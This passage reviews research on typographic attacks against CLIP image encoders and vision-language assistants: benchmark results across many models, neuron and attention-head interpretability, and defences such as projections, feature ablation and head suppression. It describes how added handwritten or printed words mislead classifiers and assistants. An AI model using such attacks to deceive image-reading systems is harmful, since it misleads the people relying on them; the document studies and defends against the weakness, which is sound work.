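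Each photograph and its painted-over copy both contain the paper, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of the paper itself. The test is also easy because it has only two labels. A half-hidden clock is probably still more similar to "clock" than to "taxi", but with a thousand labels CLIP might classify it as a barometer. Covering an object could therefore do more harm in tests with many classes, despite the high scores on the painted-over copies.

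For ImageNet-Atr, a model trained only on images without writing can serve as the control. Cao and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 this way, and its accuracy fell from 70.77% to 68.78% when they added words to the test images. Their comparable model trained on all the data lost 33 points. The words covered the same areas for both models, so if they had hidden much that was needed for recognition, the first model should have lost far more than two points. On this estimate, covering the object explains at most about 6% of the 33-point drop, and the rest depends on what the model learned from images with writing. The larger ViT-L/14 models give a similar result, with losses of 1.7 and 34.5 points.

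Hiding part of the object affects the attack success rate less. It may lead the model to predict another breed of dog, but it is very unlikely to make the model predict a waste container. A high success rate for one particular class is therefore good evidence that the model is reading the word, even without a control.

### Differences between models

Across 99 models, the handwritten notes in SCAM lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and the printed words lowered it by 36. The table shows some of these models.

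| Model | Training data | Writing removed | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50x4 | OpenAI | 98.2% | 32.9% | 26.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 96.5% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 97.6% | 39.7% | 20.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 99.1% | 62.5% | 48.2% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 99.4% | 70.9% | 58.9% |
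| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI (Google) | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |

The average drop of 26 points slightly understates the effect on models that people would use. Thirteen of the 99 models come from small training runs in the DataComp project. Their accuracy barely changed when the word was present, but they were also worse at recognising the objects without it (73% to 91%). They had probably not learned to read well enough for a word to mislead them. Without these models, the average drop is about 30 points.

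Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that printed words are a reliable substitute for handwriting in this kind of test. Their results support this on which pictures are vulnerable. Among models that do well on the painted-over copies, the printed word succeeded on about 95% of the pictures where the handwritten one did. But on average it also succeeded on 154 pictures, out of 1,162, where the handwritten one failed, so tests with printed text tend to overstate how often a handwritten note would work on CLIP.

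Training data made a large difference. The most useful comparison is between several ViT-B/16 models trained for the same length of time on different selections from CommonPool, DataComp's collection of unfiltered web pairs. The model trained on the unfiltered pool chose the object in 88.7% of SCAM's photographs, while the model trained on pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 had selected by CLIP score did so in 71.2%. Models trained on pairs whose images or captions resembled ImageNet's classes reached 91.0% and 91.8%, so filtering doesn't always lower accuracy. In ViT-L/14 models with much more training, filtering by CLIP score again lowered accuracy by about 17 points, from 74.7% to 57.6%.

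This fits with Lin and colleagues' finding that CLIP-based filters favour captions that repeat words visible in the image. Among the CommonPool models, those trained on pairs selected by such filters are also easier to mislead.

Comparisons across other datasets are harder to interpret because the amount of training also differs. A ViT-B/16 that had processed about 1 billion samples selected by DataComp scored 80.1% on SCAM, and one that had processed 13 billion scored 68.4%. The models trained on LAION-2B had processed up to 39 billion. Some of the apparent robustness of the CommonPool models may be due to shorter training.

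OpenAI's models did worst at every size, and it isn't clear why. The obvious suspect is the unpublished training data.

The number of parameters had no visible relation to the accuracy drop. Westerhoff and colleagues also report that OpenAI's vision transformers are more robust than its ResNets, averaging 43.6% accuracy on SCAM compared with 35.8%. That difference comes mostly from ViT-B/32. The other three vision transformers average 37.9%, so the evidence that the design itself helps is weak.

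SigLIP, a variant of CLIP from Google, does better. Its training scores every image-caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch, so captions don't compete within a batch as they do in CLIP. Most SigLIP models were also trained on different data from CLIP, but Westerhoff and colleagues found two pairs of SigLIP and CLIP models trained on the same dataset. The two smaller models differed by one point (77.7% against 76.7%), while the larger SigLIP model was ahead by 12.5 points (73.9% against 61.4%). With two pairs, it is hard to say whether the loss function caused the difference.

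### Legibility

Several of the remaining differences seem to depend on how well the model can read the letters. In SCAM, accuracy fell as the note took up more of the picture. A larger note also covers more of the scene, but scores were high on the copies with the writing painted over, so this alone is unlikely to explain the trend.

Westerhoff and colleagues report that models with smaller patches also tend to be easier to mislead. At 224 by 224 pixels, ViT-B/32 divides an image into 49 patches and ViT-B/16 into 196, so ViT-B/16 gets a finer view of small letters. The paper's comparison doesn't separate the effect of patch size from that of model size, but its full results include both ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 models trained on each of six datasets. ViT-B/16 did worse on SCAM for every dataset except LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller LAION dataset.

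Written words therefore affect OpenAI's ViT-B/32 unusually little. Azuma and Matsui's classification tests and Lin and colleagues' removal test also used this model, so OpenAI's other models might well have been affected more.

Higher input resolution can hurt or help. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 dropped from 40.1% to 33.9% in its higher-resolution version, but SigLIP's ViT-B/16 improved from 81.4% to 85.7% when its input grew from 224 to 512 pixels on each side. The extra resolution may help a model recognize both the object and the word.

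Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, varied the text's appearance more systematically, though they tested assistants built on image encoders rather than CLIP alone. Larger and more opaque text lowered accuracy more, but letters only 6 pixels high still lowered it by 11%, and text at 20% opacity lowered it by 16.6%. The text also reduced accuracy substantially in all sixteen positions and about two dozen colours they tried. A word can therefore affect the answer even when a person would be unlikely to notice it.

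### Systems that reuse the encoder

Many systems use CLIP's image encoder and might inherit the weakness. Fine-tuning the encoder for another task isn't enough to prevent this. Azuma and Matsui tested RegionCLIP, an object detector whose image encoder started out as CLIP's. RegionCLIP finds regions of a picture that may contain an object and compares each with the names of possible objects.

They added a wrong word inside the box around every object in COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They gave the detector the correct boxes, so it only had to label the objects. Its average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right, fell from 65.5 to 25.0. On LVIS, a collection with many more categories, it fell from 50.2 to 31.9.

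Image-and-language assistants are a more complicated case because a language model writes the answer from the encoder's output. LLaVA, a family of open assistants, uses OpenAI's ViT-L/14 encoder. Cheng and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 and another open assistant, InstructBLIP, on 1,570 multiple-choice questions about pictures, with and without a misleading word.

| Question about | Added word | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
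|---|---|---|---|
| the object | another class | 97.8% → 35.6% | 97.8% → 66.4% |
| its colour | a wrong colour | 89.5% → 59.5% | 86.8% → 59.5% |
| the number of objects | a wrong number | 74.4% → 40.0% | 84.2% → 58.4% |
| common-sense reasoning | a wrong answer | 88.3% → 45.7% | 83.3% → 59.4% |

The written words also changed answers about colours and quantities, so an assistant can recognise the object and still answer a question incorrectly because of the writing.

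These assistants are now several generations old. Westerhoff and colleagues tested newer ones on SCAM, asking each to choose between the object's name and the written word. Numbers with a "B" give each model's approximate size in billions of parameters.

| Assistant | Writing removed | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with Llama 3, 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
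| LLaVA-1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

All four LLaVA models in the table use the same OpenAI encoder, which scored 33.9% when Westerhoff and colleagues tested it as part of CLIP. The LLaVA models, which attach different language models to it, score from 39.5% to 84.9%, so the encoder alone doesn't determine how often an assistant will follow the writing. When Cheng and colleagues used a picture of a cat with the word "dog" on it, LLaVA could distinguish the animal from the writing, while CLIP with the same encoder and simple labels could not. The encoder's output therefore contained information about both the animal and the word.

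Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that a larger language model can make up for a weak encoder. The largest LLaVA and Gemma models did best within their families. But the 12-billion-parameter Gemma did worse than the 4-billion one, and Llama 3.2 Vision did worse than a LLaVA model less than half its size. Models of different sizes can also differ in their training, so size may not explain these results.

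A better encoder did not help LLaVA-1.5, which suggests that assistants don't inherit the weakness mainly from the encoder. Westerhoff and colleagues replaced the encoder in the 7-billion-parameter version with another ViT-L/14 that scores 74.8% on SCAM by itself, more than twice the original's score, and repeated LLaVA's training. The new assistant scored 45.5%, compared with 54.7% for the original. Its accuracy on the painted-over copies also fell, from 97.2% to 89.7%, so it was a weaker assistant in general. The writing lowered accuracy by about the same amount in both, 44 points for the new assistant and 42 for the original.

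The experiment used only one small language model and didn't tune the training for the new encoder, so replacing the encoder more carefully might still work. But the result makes it hard to argue that the encoder is the main cause. Someone choosing an encoder for an assistant can't rely on its SCAM score alone.

The wording of the question can also affect how much written words lower a model's accuracy. When Cheng and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 for only the letter of the right option, adding words to the picture lowered its accuracy by 42 points. The drop was 32 points when they told the model to focus on colours, shapes and composition, 20 when they had it describe the picture in detail before answering, and 18 when they added a further round of description.

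A simple warning did not have this effect. When Westerhoff and colleagues added "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to their question, the assistants, which still had to reply with a single letter, were about as easy to mislead as before. The written description may help because it gives the language model text about the object to compare with the word on the note. But the two studies used different models and pictures, and neither tests this explanation separately.

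GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, so their scores may not hold for the assistants that have replaced them. GPT-4o's remaining drop of 2.7 points corresponds to about 31 of SCAM's 1,162 photographs.

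## Neurons and directions that carry the meaning of written words

Some neurons in CLIP's image encoder respond to photographs of a thing, to drawings of it and to its written name. Goh and colleagues called them multimodal neurons. These neurons could explain typographic attacks simply. If one neuron responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, its activation alone doesn't show which of the two is in the picture. There is good evidence that such neurons exist, but much less that they cause the errors. Researchers who reduced the errors by changing CLIP's vectors removed large groups of directions rather than single neurons.

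### Finding multimodal neurons

In the ResNet versions of CLIP, a neuron is one channel of a layer, a filter that produces a number (its activation) for each location in the picture. Goh and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer, which has about 2,560 neurons in RN50x4, the model they examined most closely. They used three methods to work out what a neuron responds to:

1. They ran a large collection of images through the network and looked at those that activated the neuron most. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh noticed the first multimodal neuron this way.
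2. They used feature visualisation, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to increase the neuron's activation. Fortune (2021) described the result for a neuron associated with gold: shiny yellow, coin-like objects together with the word "gold".
3. They rendered English dictionary words as images and recorded which ones activated the neuron most.

The best evidence that a neuron responds to writing is a strong response to a word rendered on a plain background, where there is no picture to cause it. A Spider-Man film poster usually has his name on it, so a strong response to the poster could come from the costume or the letters.

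Feature visualisation works poorly for a neuron that responds to several different things, because the optimised image tends to mix them or show only one. Goh and colleagues therefore developed a version that steers the image toward a chosen theme, such as text or faces. Let $g(x)$ be the activations of an early layer for image $x$, and let $f$ be the rest of the calculation up to the neuron. They trained a linear probe with weights $w$ to recognise the theme from $g(x)$, then maximised

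$$f(g(x)) + w^{T}\left(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\right)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The second term favours early activations that both fit the theme and raise the neuron's activation.

The first multimodal neuron found in CLIP, number 244 in RN50x4, responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to the written word "spider". By comparison, a neuron that detects people in Inception v1, an older image classifier, responds to photographed faces but not noticeably to drawn faces or text. The name "multimodal" comes from neuroscience, where a 2005 study reported human neurons that each responded to photographs, drawings and the written name of one person, such as the actress Halle Berry.

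Looking only at the images that activate a neuron most strongly can make it seem more specific than it is. For a few neurons, Goh and colleagues also sampled images from the rest of the activation range and labelled them by hand. In a set of about 650 images for a "Donald Trump" neuron, more than 90% of those with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to him. But the neuron also responded, more weakly, to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence.

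### What the sample of 50 neurons shows

Goh and colleagues classified 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer. They judged 76% (38 neurons) to be interpretable and 18% to respond to several unrelated things that were each interpretable, and they could not interpret the remaining 6%. The 95% confidence interval for the 76% is 64% to 88%, so they would probably find most neurons in this layer interpretable.

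The interval covers only the error from looking at 50 neurons instead of all of them. It doesn't account for the chance that other people would judge the same neurons differently. The sample also had no comparison group, such as random combinations of neurons rated the same way. Goh and colleagues say only that, in their experience, single neurons are easier to interpret than random directions.

An interpretable neuron isn't necessarily multimodal, so the 76% may include neurons that don't respond to both objects and words. Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) separately reports Goh as saying that a majority of CLIP's neurons show signs of multimodality. Neither claim is about how much a neuron affects the label.

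### Meaning and spelling

Many of the neurons respond to what a word means. A neuron for yellow responds to the colour and to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon", and one for happiness responds to smiles and to "joy".

A handful of neurons respond to letters instead. One detects "-ing", and its activation depends roughly on how many single-letter changes separate a string from "-ing". It also responds to "-ing" in different font sizes and when rotated. Goh and colleagues suspect that such neurons help CLIP represent text it can't fully read. Other neurons seem to combine spelling with meaning. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except their first letters, though Goh and colleagues haven't ruled out coincidence.

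To see how the neurons represent a word together, Goh and colleagues built what they call image-based word embeddings. They render a word as an image, pass it through the image encoder, and subtract the average over 10,000 English words. If $R(w)$ is the picture of word $w$, $h$ gives the neuron activations for a picture, and $V$ is the set of words, the embedding is

$$e(w)=h(R(w))-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w'\in V}h(R(w'))$$

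The subtraction matters because all the pictures show black letters on a white background, which makes their vectors very similar. Without the subtraction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" have a cosine similarity of about 0.98. Suppose the vectors for two word pictures share a component of length 7, and each also has its own component of length 1, at right angles to everything else. Their cosine similarity is $49/(49+1)=0.98$, although the words have nothing in common. Removing the shared component reduces the similarity to zero.

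The nearest neighbours of a word give some idea of what remains. The table lists the eight nearest for CLIP and, for comparison, the five nearest for older word vectors learned from text alone.

| Word | Nearest in CLIP's word images | Nearest in vectors learned from text |
|---|---|---|
| France | French, Francis, Paris, Les, Des, Sans, Le, Pairs | Austria, Belgium, Germany, Italy, Greece |
| Jesus | Christ, God, Bible, Gods, Praise, Christians, Lord, Christian | God, Sati, Christ, Satan, Indra |
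| xbox | Xbox, Gaming, Nintendo, Playstation, Console, Box, Lightbox, Sony | Amiga, Playstation, Msx, Ipod, Sega |

"Nintendo" looks nothing like "xbox", so it must be close to "xbox" because of its meaning. "Lightbox" is probably close to "xbox" because it also ends in "box", and "Pairs" is presumably close to "France" because it looks like "Paris". The image encoder therefore represents both what a word means and how it is spelled. Goh and colleagues also found that arithmetic with these vectors sometimes works ("King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" gives "Queen"), provided they first mask neurons for letter strings such as "-ing".

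CLIP seems to link written words to their meanings only in the Latin alphabet. A neuron for positive messages responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke", "Gracias" and the Indonesian "Selamat", even though OpenAI had filtered the training data to English. But Goh and colleagues found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. It recognises Arabic, Chinese and Japanese writing only well enough to activate neurons for the corresponding regions. Goh and colleagues don't know whether this difference arises because more text in other European languages got through the filter, or because a new language is easier to learn once a model has learned the alphabet.

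### Does the finance neuron cause the error?

Neuron 1330 in RN50x4, the finance neuron, is the clearest example of a multimodal neuron that may be linked to a wrong label. It responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", the text that made CLIP label more than a third of Goh and colleagues' test photographs as piggy banks.

A linear probe computes the score of class $k$ from the activations $x_n$ as $z_k=b_k+\sum_n w_{kn}x_n$. If writing "$$$" on a picture of a dog raises the activation of neuron 1330 by $\Delta$, its contribution to the piggy-bank score rises by $w\Delta$, where $w$ is the neuron's weight for that class. The probe classifies the picture as a piggy bank if the changes across all neurons put the piggy-bank score above the dog score.

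Zero-shot classification works in a similar way, except that the prompt supplies the weights. If one ignores where things are in the picture, the score is approximately

$$\frac{x_{\text{img}}^{T}\,W\,x_{\text{text}}}{\lVert x_{\text{img}}\rVert\,\lVert x_{\text{text}}\rVert}$$

where $x_{\text{img}}$ contains the neuron activations, $x_{\text{text}}$ is the prompt's vector and $W$ is a fixed matrix. The vector $Wx_{\text{text}}$ then plays the role of the probe's weights.

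OpenAI described the attack as "forcing the finance neuron to fire", but the researchers did this by writing on the picture, which changes many neurons at once. The finance neuron, number 1330, might cause most of the change in label, or it might contribute little while other neurons that respond to dollar signs cause the change. Testing this would require holding neuron 1330 at its activation for the unaltered picture and checking whether the error disappears. Goh and colleagues don't report such a test. They also write that typographic attacks only work on models with multimodal neurons, but they don't test this on a model that can read but lacks such neurons.

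They did intervene on neurons in a different experiment, on words for emotions. For each of several emotions, they identified the neuron that should contribute most to its score. They then gave the network a blank image, raised that neuron's activation, and confirmed that the emotion's score increased. This shows that a single neuron can raise a label's score, but not that it can outweigh the visual evidence of a dog, because a blank image contains nothing that supports a competing label.

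Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, worked out how to calculate a neuron's contribution exactly in this type of model. After the last convolutional layer, several attention heads combine the locations into one vector. The contribution of neuron $n$ to that vector is

$$r^{n}=\sum_{h}\sum_{i} a_i^{h}\,z_{i,n}\,W^{n,h}$$

where $z_{i,n}$ is the neuron's activation at location $i$, $a_i^h$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to the location, and $W^{n,h}$ is the direction in which that head writes the neuron's output. Adding up all the neurons gives the image vector. One could calculate $r^{1330}\cdot(t_{\text{piggy bank}}-t_{\text{dog}})$, where each $t$ is the vector of a prompt, with and without the dollar signs. The change would measure how much of the shift between the two labels passes through the finance neuron, before CLIP rescales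 the vector.

Bu and Gandelsman used the method to outline objects and track changes in datasets, not to study typographic attacks. Their results suggest that a name like "finance neuron" is too simple, because a neuron's effect depends on which attention head it acts through. For example, one neuron that responds to butterflies contributes through one of the heads mainly when the picture shows clothing with butterflies on it. Approximating each neuron's total contribution by one direction lowered the ImageNet accuracy of a larger ResNet CLIP from 70.7% to 66.9%, while using a separate direction for each combination of neuron and head kept it at 70.7%.

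Switching off a single neuron can also be misleading. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) studied the vision transformer ViT-B/32 and found that many neurons encode the same concept, so the others compensate when one is missing. To show this compensation, they replaced the activations of all the neurons in one layer with averages and let the later layers recalculate. ImageNet accuracy was 52.3%. It was only 29.6% when they averaged out just the neurons' contributions through later attention heads and held everything else fixed, so that the later layers could not adjust.

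So even if the error persisted after someone switched off a neuron, that neuron could still have contributed to it. Gandelsman and colleagues also found that each neuron's effect through the later heads matters for fewer than 2% of images, and that many neurons respond to unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. It isn't clear how far this applies to the finance neuron, which belongs to a ResNet.

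Some concepts may have no neuron of their own. CLIP often recognised photographs that OpenAI's researchers had taken of San Francisco, but they found no neuron for the city. They suspect that CLIP represents it either as a direction (a particular combination of many neurons) or in some more complex form.

### Separating spelling from appearance

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, looked for such directions in the image vector itself. They first tested how ViT-B/32 represents written words by using only its image encoder to match photographs to pictures of written class names. This gave the right class for 10.6% of ImageNet photographs and 15.6% of photographs in Places365, a collection of scenes, compared with 0.1% and 0.27% by chance. A written name and the thing it names therefore get related vectors, but the link is much weaker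 than between a photograph and a text prompt, which gave the right class for 56.7% of ImageNet photographs.

They then rendered random letter strings, such as "vfnpcd", and used CLIP to pick the matching string from among 20,000. It picked correctly for 61.8% of them, compared with 76.4% for real words. Most of these strings almost certainly never appeared in CLIP's training captions, so CLIP must be able to represent a string's spelling even when the string has no known meaning.

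To separate the two abilities, Materzyńska and colleagues trained a matrix $W$ that maps CLIP's 512-dimensional vectors to fewer dimensions. They used ImageNet photographs with and without an added word, pictures of the word alone, and the corresponding text. The "learn to spell" version brings a picture with a word close to the word's text and to the picture of the word alone. The "forget to spell" version brings a photograph with an added word close to the same photograph without it and to the object's name. The final form of each version also pushes apart one kind of pair that the other brings together.

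A penalty $\lVert I-WW^{T}\rVert$ keeps the rows of $W$ close to orthogonal and of length 1, so that $W$ mostly selects directions instead of stretching them. Without the penalty, the "forget to spell" version was only 12.9% accurate on unaltered ImageNet photographs. The spelling version worked best with 64 dimensions, and the "forget to spell" version with 256.

| Test | Original CLIP | Learn to spell | Forget to spell |
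|---|---|---|---|
| Label an ImageNet photograph | 56.7% | 0.2% | 50.4% |
| Label it with a word added | 33.0% | 0.1% | 40.6% |
| Match a rendered word to its text | 76.3% | 91.9% | 1.4% |
| Match a rendered nonsense string to its text | 61.9% | 88.2% | 0.1% |
| Match a photograph with an added word to a rendering of the word | 98.9% | 99.6% | 9.1% |

The spelling directions contain almost nothing that helps to label objects, and the others retain most of it. This would be impossible if CLIP represented spelling and appearance in exactly the same directions. The distinction between an apple with "iPod" on it and an actual iPod therefore survives in the image vector, but CLIP's usual score doesn't use it. For any orthogonal projection $P$, the similarity of an image vector $u$ and a text vector $v$ splits into two parts:

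$$u\cdot v=(Pu)\cdot(Pv)+\big((I-P)u\big)\cdot\big((I-P)v\big)$$

If $P$ selects the spelling directions, the first part measures how well the writing matches the label's name, and the second measures everything else. CLIP adds the two parts, so a good spelling match can make up for a poor match in appearance.

The separation isn't complete. With the "forget to spell" projection, a photograph with an added word was still matched to a plain rendering of that word, out of about 20,000 candidates, 9.1% of the time. Materzyńska and colleagues describe the two sets of directions as orthogonal subspaces, but the penalty applies to each matrix separately, and nothing in the training makes the two sets orthogonal to each other. The projection also acts only on the finished vector, so it doesn't show that earlier layers process words and objects separately. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression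 of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* similarly criticizes the work for not locating the units responsible.

Materzyńska and colleagues also showed that the directions affect the pictures an image generator produces when CLIP steers it. The generator adjusts a picture until its CLIP vector matches the prompt's, and it often drew the prompt's letters into the picture. Recognisable text appeared about 25 percentage points more often with the spelling projection than with the original vectors, and about 29 points less often with the other projection.

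As a defence, the "forget to spell" projection raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2% on 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels. Because the gain came from removing directions, it is evidence that those directions contributed to the errors. A general improvement in recognising objects can't explain the gain, because accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs fell by 6.4 points. On ImageNet photographs with an added word, accuracy rose by only 7.6 points. At those rates, the projection would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 46% of the pictures contained a misleading word.

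### Switching off features that respond to writing

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to intervene at the last layer of ViT-B/32 in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Theirs had 49,152 features for a vector of 768 numbers.

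They compared pictures with and without added words and selected the features whose average activation was clearly higher with the words, along with features that pointed in similar directions. This comparison shows only a correlation. Setting the 495 selected features, about 1% of the dictionary, to zero raised accuracy on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs from 54% to 79% and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. Accuracy on RTA-100 rose by only six points, from 66% to 72%, so much of the problem remained.

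Joseph and colleagues also report that steering features can promote far more concepts than steering neurons. When they sampled a quarter of the features and a quarter of the neurons, the features could strongly promote about 550 words from a 5,000-word vocabulary, and the neurons could strongly promote about 50. But there were 64 times as many features as neurons, so each neuron promoted more words on average than each feature.

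The result is direct evidence that features selected for responding to writing cause some of the errors, but it is little evidence about multimodal neurons. A feature for one concept, such as finance, would respond only to the few pictures with a related word, so its average activation over the whole set would hardly rise. The selection therefore probably favoured features that respond to almost any writing. Joseph and colleagues' examples fit this, since the pictures that activate the selected features most strongly contain text.

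## Locating and suppressing the attention heads that read

A small share of the attention heads in CLIP's vision transformers carries much of the information about written words into the image vector. Researchers have found such heads in models of very different sizes. On one standard test, switching them off recovers 60% to 73% of the accuracy lost to misleading words. The models can still read to some extent afterwards, and the method has helped little with assistants that answer questions about pictures.

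### Splitting the image vector into contributions

The layers of a vision transformer never overwrite the class token. The attention heads only add to it, and so does the small network that follows them in each layer, called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The final class token is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers added. CLIP's last projection is linear, so the image vector is a sum as well. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, wrote it as

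$$u=Pz^{0}+\sum_{l,h,i}c_{l,h,i}+\sum_{l}m_{l},\qquad c_{l,h,i}=a_i^{l,h}\,P\,W^{l,h}z_i^{l-1}$$

Here $z^0$ is the class token's starting vector, $P$ is the projection and $m_l$ is the contribution of the MLP in layer $l$. The term $c_{l,h,i}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ brings in from position $i$: the attention weight $a_i^{l,h}$ times that position's vector, after the head's own matrix $W^{l,h}$ and the projection. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step.)

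Every term is a vector in the space that images and captions share, so the similarity between a picture and the prompt "iPod" splits into one number per head, apart from the final rescaling to length 1.

To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced some of them with their averages over ImageNet's validation images. Replacing the contributions of all the MLPs lowered the accuracy of three LAION-trained models by between one and three percentage points. Replacing the contributions of all the attention layers except the last four also made little difference. Almost all the differences between image vectors therefore come directly from those four layers. Earlier layers can still matter a great deal indirectly, because later heads use their output.

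The TextSpan algorithm describes each head in words. It collects the head's outputs for many images and compares them with a large pool of descriptions written by ChatGPT. It picks the description whose direction accounts for the most variation in the outputs, removes that direction, and repeats. For head 8 in layer 22 of ViT-L/14, the top five descriptions were of photos with the letters V, F, D, T and X. Other heads got descriptions about colours, numbers of objects or places. These labels depend on the pool and cover only what varies most in a head's output, so a "letters" head may do other things too.

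Gandelsman and colleagues also showed that removing heads can weaken a shortcut. On Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds against land or water, removing the heads associated with backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 48% to 73%.

### When the word reaches the class token

*Dyslexify* applies the same idea to writing. It trains its two linear probes, one for the object and one for the added word, on the class token at every layer of five LAION-trained models, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG. The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did poorly in the early layers, then improved abruptly in the second half of the network and passed 99% by the last layer.

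Both probes tended to improve after an attention step and get worse after an MLP. The researchers also counted how many principal components (the directions of greatest variation) were needed to cover 95% of the variance in the class token. In ViT-B, this number mostly rose after attention and fell after the MLPs, though some late layers did the opposite. A linear probe only finds information stored in a simple form, so the MLPs may be discarding the word or storing it in a more complex form.

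These probes look only at the class token. The patches that show the word could encode it much earlier, before any head moves that information. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) gives some support for this possibility. Attacks on ImageNet pictures succeeded about 39% of the time, whether the added text was large or small. Steering the pathways that carry typographic information reduced the rate to 2.8% for large text and 1.6% for small, with only a marginal loss on clean images. Interventions limited to early layers also worked. The word probably reaches the class token in the second half of the network, while the processing of the letters starts earlier.

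### Choosing the heads and switching them off

To find the heads responsible, the *Dyslexify* researchers measured where each one directs its attention. They took 10,000 photographs with almost no writing and added words in the bottom two rows of patches. A head's score is the share of its patch attention that falls on those rows, summed over the photographs:

$$T_h=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}}A_t(x)}{\sum_{t}A_t(x)}$$

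where $A_t(x)$ is the weight that the class token gives to patch $t$ of photograph $x$ in that head. On a 14-by-14 grid, a head that spread its attention evenly would have a share of 14%. In ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all in the second half of the network. The word probe began to improve rapidly only after the layers that contain them.

The highest-scoring head in ViT-B puts more of its weight on the class token when a picture has no writing, so it brings in less from the patches. About 89% of the time, its total weight on the patches was higher for a picture with an added word than for one without. Some of the exceptions make sense, because the ordinary photographs with high patch weights already contained watermarks or copyright tags.

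To test for a causal effect, the researchers set the weight that the selected heads put on the class token to chosen values and rescaled the patch weights to make up the rest. The more weight they moved to the class token, the less probable the misleading word became, and moving weight back to the patches made it more probable. The image stayed the same throughout, so what these heads take from the patches must cause part of the error.

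The full procedure needs labelled pictures but no training:

1. Rank all heads by their score.
2. Take the next head and set its contribution to the class token to zero, leaving the patch vectors alone.
3. Keep it off if accuracy on pictures with misleading words improves, and skip it otherwise.
4. Stop when switching off another head would put accuracy on ordinary pictures a full point below the original model's, or after ten skips in a row.

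The table gives the results, in per cent, on a 100-class version of ImageNet. The last column is for a much simpler defence, in which a text detector finds the writing and a program blurs it before CLIP processes the picture.

| Model | Heads off | Clean, before → after | Word added, before → after | Word blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 68.5 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 75.1 |
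| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 80.0 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 79.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 80.8 |

Switching off at most a tenth of the heads raised accuracy by 17 to 22 percentage points. On three sets of photographs with real notes, the gains ranged from 9 to 31 points. The largest loss on ordinary pictures was 1.7 points, when ViT-L classified types of aircraft. In a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, misleading words cut accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the heads brought it back to 81.4%.

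Blurring worked better than switching off heads for all five models and changed clean accuracy by at most 0.3 points. On this evidence, blurring is the better choice for someone who only wants protection from added words and can run a text detector on every picture. Switching off heads requires no extra computation per picture, and it helps explain how the model works.

### Measuring what a head passes on

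A head can attend strongly to a patch with writing and still pass on something else, such as the colour of the paper. This is the main objection to the attention score in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. The paper therefore examines what each head outputs.

They trained a separate sparse encoder for every head in the last 20% of the layers, so each feature belongs to exactly one head. Like a sparse autoencoder, each encoder represents its head's output with a few active features. A shared decoder uses the features of all the heads to predict what the attention layer adds. They trained on ImageNet images without using the labels.

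They scored the features in two ways. The Clarity Score is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the $N$ pictures that activate feature $c$ most:

$$\text{CS}(c)=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(u_i,u_j)$$

A feature for Siamese cats scores high because the pictures that activate it look alike, while a feature for writing scores low because it responds to book covers, product labels and watermarks, which have little in common besides the writing.

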